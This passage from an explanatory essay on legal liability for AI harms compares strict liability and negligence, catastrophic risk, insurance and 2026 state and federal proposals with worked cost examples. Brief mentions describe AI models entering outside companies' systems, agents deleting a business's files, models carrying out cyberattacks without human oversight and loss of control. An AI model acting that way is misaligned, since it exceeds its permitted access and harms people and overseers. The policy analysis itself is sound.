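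| Most dangerous answers allowed | Developer's cheapest choice | Yearly cost, with damages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | No checker | none |
| 1 in 250,000 | Checker | $4 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | Checker and research | $5 million |
| None | Checker and research | $7 million |

With a limit of 1 in 500,000, the developer does the hidden research even though nobody has to prove that it was possible. The court would still need some reason to think that rate was achievable, most likely a rival's record. If the research did not exist, a limit that strict would work like strict liability, as would a benchmark set by a rival with two checkers.

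Buiten favours a risk-utility test based on the AI's design rather than on its failure rate alone. The test would apply different standards to different kinds of defect and consider how much control manufacturers and users have. But a court can only weigh design choices it knows about, so the problem of hidden precautions returns. A pure failure-rate test would instead require a reliable count of failures, which nobody has for a general-purpose chatbot.

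### Making the manufacturer pay when nobody was careless

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for accidents that involve a robot's operator, its manufacturer and an injured third party. In the dosing example, these could be the parent who asks the question, the developer and the child. A careless operator pays for the harm, and a careless victim bears her own loss. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect.

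In their model, expected harm falls in proportion as the manufacturer spends more on research. Suppose that, in millions of dollars, harm is 16 divided by research spending r. The total cost is then

r + 16/r.

If the manufacturer spends $4 million on safety, $4 million of harm remains, for a total of $8 million. Spending $2 million or $8 million gives a total of $10 million. Operators and victims take care because carelessness would cost them money. The manufacturer expects to pay for the accidents that still happen, so it spends $4 million, which is best for society because it gives the lowest total.

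Guerra and colleagues argue that competition would then favour safer robots even if buyers could not tell which ones were safer. A dosing assistant with the checker would cost its developer 80 cents per answer in checking and damages, while one without it would cost $1 in damages, so the safer assistant could be sold for less. Without liability, the checker would make it 40 cents more expensive per answer than a dangerous rival that looked the same to users.

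The rule can also lead people to overuse robots, because a careful operator pays nothing for the remaining risk. Guerra and colleagues suggest that manufacturers would charge for use, as a carmaker might charge by the mile. The developer of the dosing assistant could add 40 cents to the price of each answer. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to charge more for a question about doses than for a recipe, which would be hard under a flat subscription.

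The model assumes that operators respond to the threat of liability by taking care. If they don't, the manufacturer owes nothing for the accidents in which they were careless. Suppose courts blamed the parent for more than half of the injuries that remain after the checker. The $1 million of research would then save less than $1 million in damages, so the developer would stop doing it. George McGee's 23 strikeouts before the Key Largo crash suggest that carelessness with automated systems is not rare.

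Guerra and colleagues exclude robots that operate with no human control, so their results do not cover a software agent that nobody supervises. They also assume that a manufacturer keeps any safety improvement it finds. That is doubtful for language models, since retraining can bring back old errors, and the developer has to keep paying for tests.

### How much of a service to offer

The analysis so far has covered only how carefully the developer runs its service. The developer also chooses its activity level, which is whether to run the service at all and for how many people.

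Suppose again that the dosing service earns $3 million a year after paying for the checker and still causes $4 million of harm a year. Suppose also, unlike in the earlier examples, that nobody would be harmed without it. If the service has no other benefits, society would be $1 million a year better off without it. A strictly liable developer would lose $1 million a year and so would withdraw the service. Under negligence, the developer would keep running the service and earn $3 million a year.

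Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the choice of route careless. If drivers were strictly liable, he would have to weigh the view against the added risk.

But if users also gain $5 million that the developer cannot charge for, the service is worth $4 million a year to society, and withdrawing it is a mistake.

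| | No benefit beyond what the developer earns | Users gain another $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | Withdraw | Keep |
| Negligence | Keep | Keep |
| Strict liability | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| Strict liability with a subsidy equal to the extra benefit | Withdraw | Keep |

In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell argued for the combination in the last row. Gabriel Weil likewise suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for useful kinds of AI development. They are right in principle, since only the combination gives the best result in both columns, but the government would have to estimate the $5 million.

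The objection about external benefits depends on how much the developer can charge. Users gain an average of 50 cents per answer beyond what they pay. If the developer could raise its price by 10 cents without losing users, it would break even under strict liability and the mistake would disappear. That is probably possible for a specialist service, much less realistic for a free chatbot, and impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download for free.

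Even an accurate yearly subsidy would not correct decisions about particular answers, such as Ramakrishnan's example of how freely a model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. In the earlier refusal example, an assistant with the checker could prevent 2 injuries a year by declining 100,000 questions. Each refusal would save a strictly liable developer $20 in damages but would save society only $15, before counting users' time. If the average user lost $30 worth of time finding a pharmacist, the assistant should answer. The developer would still refuse, with or without a $5 million grant.

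Negligence avoids this mistake if courts accept that answering was reasonable. But if a refusal costs users only $5, the assistant should refuse, and under negligence the developer may let it keep answering because victims cannot prove that refusing would have been better.

### Whether releasing a model can itself be careless

The argument that negligence ignores activity levels also underlies Weil's dispute with Ramakrishnan over models that fail in ways nobody can predict or prevent. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause, even if they took reasonable precautions.

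Ramakrishnan cites earlier cases to support his answer that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead said they had taken reasonable precautions.

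These authorities work best when the danger clearly outweighs the benefit. The dosing service is a closer case. Keeping it is right as long as users gain more than $1 million beyond what they pay, but a jury could hardly measure that gain. A decision about release is also all or nothing, while strict liability gives the developer a reason to reconsider each market it enters and each kind of question it answers. Ramakrishnan is persuasive about models that plainly should not have been released, but Weil's point holds for many smaller decisions.

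### When two machines injure each other's users

Shavell's main result concerns accidents between two self-driving cars and is surprising for supporters of strict liability. Suppose two such cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. If each owner is strictly liable to the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, which leaves each $25,000 worse off, the same as with no liability.

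The effect on safety can be large. In Shavell's example, spending another $1,000 on a safer car reduces the expected number of accidents by 0.025. That prevents $1,250 of harm, so the spending is worthwhile, but the buyer does not spend the money because he would save only $625. Making manufacturers strictly liable to the people in the other car does not help, because manufacturers pass the cost on to their own customers, who receive compensation for their own losses.

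Shavell would have the liable party pay damages to the state instead. Each owner would then bear her own $25,000 loss and pay another $25,000, directly or through the manufacturer's charges, so she would take the full $50,000 into account. Accident victims would rely on their own insurance.

The result depends on both sides causing and suffering harm. A dosing assistant can injure a child, but the child does not injure the developer, so ordinary strict liability does not cancel out in this way. Shavell says that it may work tolerably well when injurers and victims are different people. His scheme would also suit chatbots poorly because the state needs to learn about accidents from someone other than the victims, who would gain nothing by reporting them. Self-driving cars record their collisions, but no device records that a wrong dose has made someone ill. The closest AI parallel to his cars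 would be two companies' software agents that deal with each other and cause losses to both companies.

### The cost of paying victims twice over

Mark Geistfeld objects to broad strict liability because of the cost of compensating people. In the abstract of his *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he points out that many victims already have health insurance or similar cover. Strict liability would add a second layer of insurance, which the developer would buy and its customers would pay for through higher prices. People could end up worse off even if the rule made AI safer.

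Whether strict liability is better than negligence depends on whether its safety gain exceeds its added cost. Under strict liability, the dosing developer does the hidden research, which costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of harm. It then pays $2 million to the 2 people still injured. Suppose that compensating them through lawyers and liability insurers costs 50 cents more per dollar than compensating them through their own insurance. That adds $1 million, which exactly cancels the net gain from the research. Strict liability is therefore better only if the extra cost is below 50 cents per dollar. This comparison omits the cost of arguing about fault, which counts against negligence.

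Geistfeld's argument is strongest where victims have good insurance. Health insurance pays for treatment, but it doesn't usually replace lost wages or compensate for pain, and some Americans have none. A business whose files an AI agent deleted may also have no insurance for the loss. Shavell also thinks people's own insurance compensates them more cheaply than tort law does, but unlike Geistfeld, he would keep injurers fully liable, without the money going to victims.

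### What trials over fault reveal

Negligence may have an advantage that the basic model leaves out. In a 2022 article that Ramakrishnan discusses, Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that a plaintiff who has to prove fault investigates the company's decisions, and that what she finds can damage its reputation. A plaintiff who can win without proving fault has less reason to investigate. If a trial over the dosing assistant revealed that $1 million of research would prevent 2 injuries a year, later courts could treat that research as part of reasonable care.

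This works only if the evidence becomes public, and in AI cases it often doesn't. Many lawsuits over chatbots and automated cars have settled before trial. Ramakrishnan also doubts that strict liability would stop plaintiffs from investigating, because they can still win punitive damages by proving serious wrongdoing. He adds that it is arguably unfair to make someone with a strong claim bear extra costs and uncertainty so that the public can learn more.

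Liability also affects which records companies keep. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers under their rule to record how people use robots, so that they can prove an operator was careless. Ramakrishnan describes an incentive to avoid keeping records. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can log what users do with it, but one that publishes the weights cannot, so the victims of a cyberattack may never prove which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a developer that published the weights to avoid being identified would risk having to justify the more dangerous form of release to a jury. Under strict liability, publishing the weights would not increase the damages it owed, and it would owe nothing if the victims could not prove that the attacker used its model.

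## Which rule gives the strongest incentive to prevent catastrophic failures

In the economic models, a developer can pay for all the harm it causes, but a catastrophe could cost more than any AI company owns. Bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, so the company has too little reason to spend money preventing the worst outcomes. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because victims can win a judgment in court and still be unable to collect it. The problem weakens both strict liability and negligence, but in different ways.

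### A $200 billion catastrophe and a $5 billion developer

Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe that costs $200 billion. The chance is 2% without special precautions. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 1%. An advanced programme costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%.

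The table shows the costs in millions of dollars. The developer pays for the programme and, where it would be liable, also bears an expected loss of $5 billion multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe.

| Safety programme | Cost to society | Developer's cost: strict liability | Developer's cost: negligence, advanced programme required | Developer's cost: negligence, comprehensive programme required |
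|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme. It costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion more in expected harm. But it would reduce a strictly liable developer's own expected loss by only $45 million, because the developer can't lose more than the $5 billion it owns. The developer therefore chooses the basic programme.

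If negligence law requires the advanced programme, the developer complies, because it would rather pay $50 million and owe nothing than face an average cost of $60 million with the basic programme. Negligence works better here because compliance removes all of the developer's liability risk, while under strict liability extra care only makes bankruptcy less likely.

A stricter court that required the comprehensive programme would get a worse result. Compliance would cost $200 million, so the developer would go back to the basic programme and risk liability. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive programmes, depending on how closely courts follow the reductions in risk. But on his figures, no standard of care would make this developer choose the comprehensive programme.

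The size of a possible disaster matters as well as its probability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release could help persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can then tell its executives that good safety practices offer some protection against insolvency, which they could not say under strict liability.

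### Unpredictable courts

The advantage of negligence depends on the developer knowing what the court will require. Suppose it is certain to lose in court if it has only the basic programme, and has a chance *q* of losing even with the advanced one. It chooses the advanced programme only if

50 + 25*q* < 60,

which means that *q* must be below 40%. If it has a 90% chance of losing with the basic programme, *q* must be below 20%. After a $200 billion disaster, few developers could be so confident of winning. In the radiology experiment, about 75% of mock jurors blamed the doctor who read the scan once and 53% blamed the one who read it twice. If juries treated the basic and advanced programmes that way, the developer's expected costs would be about $48 million and $63 million, and it would choose the basic one.

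Proof of causation is another weak point. The advanced programme halves the risk, so it would have prevented only half of the catastrophes that happen under the basic one. A 50% chance falls just short of "more likely than not", so a court that insisted on that standard would not hold the developer liable. Weil argues that this kind of problem favours strict liability, which requires a victim to show that the model caused the harm but not that better testing would have prevented it.

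Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rule when they have strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. That reasoning would help the victims of the catastrophe, but a developer deciding what to spend cannot be sure a court will follow it.

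### How much the developer has to lose

Which rule gives the strongest incentive depends on the developer's wealth. The table shows the level of assets above which a developer would choose each programme, assuming that courts are predictable and the catastrophe costs more than the developer owns.

| Rule | Advanced programme | Comprehensive programme |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $8 billion | $37.5 billion |
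| Negligence, advanced programme required | $4 billion | Never |
| Negligence, comprehensive programme required | $8 billion | $30 billion |

A developer with $40 billion would adopt the comprehensive programme under strict liability, even if no court knew the programme existed. Under negligence, it would stop at the advanced programme if that was all the courts required. Negligence therefore gives the stronger incentive to developers that could not pay damages, while strict liability gives the stronger incentive to those with large assets, especially if courts tend to set the standard too low.

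Several leading developers are worth far more than $40 billion on paper, but much of that value reflects investors' expectations of future profit and could vanish after a catastrophe, before any victim collected damages. A wealthy company could also limit its liability by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company liable too.

### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

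Courts could impose strict liability without new legislation if they classified the development of the most capable models as abnormally dangerous. Under the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and to handling nuclear waste. Renee Henson also defends strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by AI models, in a 2024 law review article that Ramakrishnan cites.

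Their case is strongest where a careful developer would still leave a serious risk. In Ramakrishnan's example, even the comprehensive programme leaves $200 million of expected harm, and under negligence the public would bear all of it. Weil makes a similar point in a 2026 manuscript.

Ramakrishnan doubts that AI development will remain uncommon for long. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's latest model, and that Chinese models with downloadable weights would do so within a year and a half. Weil answers that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology, because they require enormous computing resources. He therefore thinks the dispute is about how much risk remains when developers take reasonable care.

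Weil's answer works better for training than for deployment. An official comment on the Third Restatement treats transmitting electricity as common usage, even though very few companies do it, because power lines reach most buildings. A court could treat a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the same way, but that would be harder to justify for a model that a developer runs only in its own laboratory.

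Another obstacle is that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to the people who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must be part of the activity itself and not come from someone's misuse. By that reasoning, a developer would not be strictly liable when a criminal uses its model to attack a power grid. The obstacle is smaller if the developer itself was running the model, as in the 2026 security tests in which models entered outside companies' systems.

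It may also be hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. They differ in how much risk they pose, and a court would have to weigh that risk much as it would in a negligence case. A legislature could avoid part of this problem by defining the rule by the size of the harm. California did this when it defined the catastrophic risks that developers must address as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But strict liability limited to the largest harms would apply where it deters least, because a developer may go bankrupt before paying for them in full.

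Finally, Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability gives the developer no credit for the good that dangerous abilities can do. A model that helps criminals break into computers may help defenders even more. This objection will grow stronger as such abilities spread, because withholding one model will then do less to stop criminals.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes strict liability for AI harms in general, partly because an AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot pose very different risks. That argument has little force against Weil, who singles out frontier models. Henderson also accepts that legislatures should write special rules for AI activities that could cause a catastrophe.

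### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's main answer to the judgment-proof problem is to let courts add punitive damages when a failure causes limited harm but reveals a risk of something far worse. A model might, for example, disable one hospital's computers in a way that could have done the same to thousands of hospitals. The damages would reflect that larger risk, and the developer would owe them before a catastrophe, while it can still pay.

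Suppose failures costing $50 million happen 40 times as often as the $200 billion catastrophe, and the safety programmes reduce both in the same proportion. The developer can pay only $5 billion of the catastrophe's cost, which leaves $195 billion uncollectable. Dividing that by 40 gives punitive damages of about $4.9 billion for each small failure. Besides ordinary damages for the small failures, the developer would expect to pay about $2 billion with the basic programme, $1.05 billion with the advanced one and $400 million with the comprehensive one. These amounts equal the costs to society, so the developer would choose the comprehensive programme.

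The method also tolerates some error. If small failures were only ten times as common as catastrophes, the correct award would be $19.5 billion, of which the developer could pay only a quarter. The developer would still choose the comprehensive programme, because even one small failure could now bankrupt it.

But the law would have to change considerably. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that no precedent bases them on harm that did not happen. He also sees no way for courts to make an exception for AI alone. A cap of three times compensatory damages, like the Florida cap at issue in *Benavides*, would limit the punitive award for a $50 million failure to $150 million. In this example, that would be enough to make the developer choose the advanced programme, but not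 the comprehensive one.

A more basic problem is that punitive damages could encourage a developer to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings but leave the underlying danger in place. For example, a filter might stop a model from disabling individual hospitals without making a nationwide failure less likely. Weil would therefore allow the extra damages only where the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would need expert evidence to decide that, and the experts would probably disagree.

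Some catastrophes may also come without warning. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks of this kind. He also accepts that making the leading developer pay for harm that rivals cause by rushing in response to its progress would be neither appropriate nor feasible. In the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he discusses laws that would require developers to carry liability insurance and would put part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

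### Compulsory insurance

Insurance premiums can make a developer pay for a catastrophe in advance, and the cover does not have to match the whole harm. If the $5 billion developer had to buy $33 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the developer would take $38 billion of possible losses into account. Under strict liability, its yearly cost for safety, premiums and its own expected loss would be $390 million with the basic programme, $240 million with the advanced one and $238 million with the comprehensive one, so it would narrowly prefer the comprehensive programme.

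The insurer must be able to tell the programmes apart. If it charged every developer the same premium, a developer would save nothing on insurance by being safer and would choose the basic programme again. For harms small enough for the insurance to cover in full, it might take no precautions at all. Economists call this moral hazard. Past claims would not help the insurer much, since a developer could go many years without a catastrophe whether its yearly risk was 1% or 0.1%.

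Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm only when their monitoring and pricing outweigh moral hazard. He works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research. He recommends requiring only a few major developers to carry insurance, and only for catastrophic risks. He would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

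*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI risk falls under ordinary business insurance policies that neither mention it nor charge for it, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. Three model providers account for more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The researchers think policies with limits in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the largest risks, including loss of control over AI systems, they suggest a mutual insurer, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support.

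A law could instead require developers to hold enough assets of their own. In the example, a strictly liable developer would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had more than $37.5 billion in assets. This requirement would be simpler than insurance because nobody would have to set a premium, but it would exclude almost every small company and university from frontier development.

### Nuclear-style liability

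American law has a special liability system for nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers it the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each power plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the plants must contribute to a pool worth more than $13 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

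Pooling pays victims more, but it does not automatically make the developer that causes the catastrophe more careful. Suppose eight developers with $5 billion each had to contribute everything they owned after any one of them caused a catastrophe. Victims could collect $40 billion instead of $5 billion, but the developer that caused the catastrophe would still lose only its own $5 billion. Left to itself, it would therefore choose the basic programme.

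The other seven would now have a reason to object. If that developer moved from the basic to the comprehensive programme, their combined expected losses would fall by $315 million, which is more than the extra $190 million the programme costs. They would gain by inspecting one another and insisting on better safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect their plants. AI companies compete much more directly than nuclear operators, and they might break antitrust law by sharing safety information without an independent body between them.

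Even a pool could not pay for the worst disasters. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee based on expert estimates of the risk each one creates. Developers would then pay for the risk of catastrophes that no court could compensate, including human extinction. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fee equal to the full estimated harm would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive programme, even if experts underestimated every risk by a factor of five. If they underestimated the risks by a factor of ten, the developer would choose the advanced programme. If they could not tell safe developers from dangerous ones, the fee would be a tax that gave developers no incentive to take more precautions.

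Insurance and risk-based fees also weaken the main argument for negligence in catastrophic cases. Negligence did better in the original example because the developer could not pay. Once premiums or fees make the developer take enough of the harm into account, strict liability encourages even precautions that no court knows about. Trout likewise finds that insurance works best alongside liability that does not depend on fault or falls on a single company. He does not expect this combination to replace regulation. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that clear liability and mandatory insurance would help governments regulate by producing better information about risks and safer designs.

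### Safe harbours and approval before release

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private organisations to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. As a reward, certified developers would not be liable in tort when customers misuse their models. Participation would be voluntary. Several certifiers could compete, with safeguards meant to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

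For a developer, certification would work like negligence with a standard known in advance, which would remove the uncertainty that can make the advanced programme unattractive. But the $5 billion developer would pay no more than $60 million to escape liability for the catastrophe, so it would refuse a certificate that required the $200 million comprehensive programme. It might accept if the certificate also protected it from many ordinary lawsuits, but the victims in those cases would lose their claims. The protection would not cover harm that a model caused without any misuse by a customer.

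A regulator can act while the developer still has money to lose. Under strict liability, the comprehensive programme costs the developer $145 million more than the basic one, so an expected fine above that amount for not adopting the comprehensive programme would lead the developer to adopt it. The power to block a release could work even better, since a delay would cost the developer revenue immediately. But the regulator must know which precautions to require. Strict liability remains useful alongside regulation because it does not depend on that knowledge.

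### The cost of looking for danger

Ramakrishnan warns that any liability rule can discourage developers from investigating their own models. A study that finds a dangerous tendency helps victims prove that the model hurt them. It is also evidence that the developer knew of the danger, which can expose the developer to punitive damages.

Suppose injured people are suing a developer for $500 million and have a 20% chance of proving that its model caused their injuries. An internal study has a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their chance to 80%, while a study that found nothing would hardly help the developer's defence. The study would add $30 million to the developer's expected damages. If its findings would save the developer only $20 million in future claims, the developer has a financial reason not to run it, even if it would prevent many injuries.

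Switching to strict liability would not solve this problem. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase the damages they receive. Proof that the model caused the harm would matter even more, because it would be most of what they needed to win. Legislators could abolish punitive damages to encourage openness, but Ramakrishnan thinks the drawback would be too serious, since compensatory damages alone can leave companies with too little reason to be careful.

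In other dangerous industries, regulators can require companies to test products and report problems. Ramakrishnan concludes that AI urgently needs a similar system, in which government bodies or neutral experts check that developers are investigating the risks properly. He sees no good reason to assume AI companies are much less self-interested than other makers of dangerous products, although some disclose serious problems voluntarily, as Anthropic did after its models entered outside systems.

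### What states have enacted

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. As Ramakrishnan notes, the law covers models that, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

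These laws partly address the disclosure problem, because a developer that stays silent about an incident now breaks the law. They do much less to make a developer choose an expensive safety programme, because it could write a plan around the basic programme and follow that. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These amounts are far below the $145 million that would change the developer's choice in the example. Neither law lets victims sue a developer for breaching these safety duties.

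### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A separate House bill would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous system. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve model weights and other records for investigators, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office. The duty to preserve records would make it harder for a developer to protect itself by keeping no evidence.

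The Senate bill under negotiation in September would back its duty to design against catastrophic risks with new government powers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the government could try to block the release of certain models, with federal courts involved. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). These powers would apply before anyone was hurt, so they would not depend on the developer's ability to pay for a disaster. Their effect would depend on whether "reasonable" meant something like the basic programme or the comprehensive one. Gold (2026) described the bill in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* as the most likely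 vehicle for action that year but reported disputes over how far it should go.

The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley promoted his plan to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead.

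Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so Hawley's standard might do little by itself to prevent a catastrophe. A developer with the basic programme could argue that it had halved the risk and was therefore not reckless. If it expected to win, it would have no financial reason to pay for the advanced programme. The criminal penalties in his bill could matter more, because bankruptcy does not protect executives from prison. But Ohm warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

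Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on 7 October. The same day, Trahan released her draft to make it easier to sue developers.

A federal duty of care could add to state liability or replace it. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework must override state laws because differing state rules are costly and confusing. In *The case for AI liability* (2025), Weil opposed an earlier proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI rules because he thought it would leave a regulatory vacuum. If the final bill overrides state AI laws but preserves ordinary tort claims, developers would face both federal oversight and lawsuits. If it also blocks tort claims, the federal government would have to identify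 every precaution worth taking, and victims would depend on Congress for compensation.
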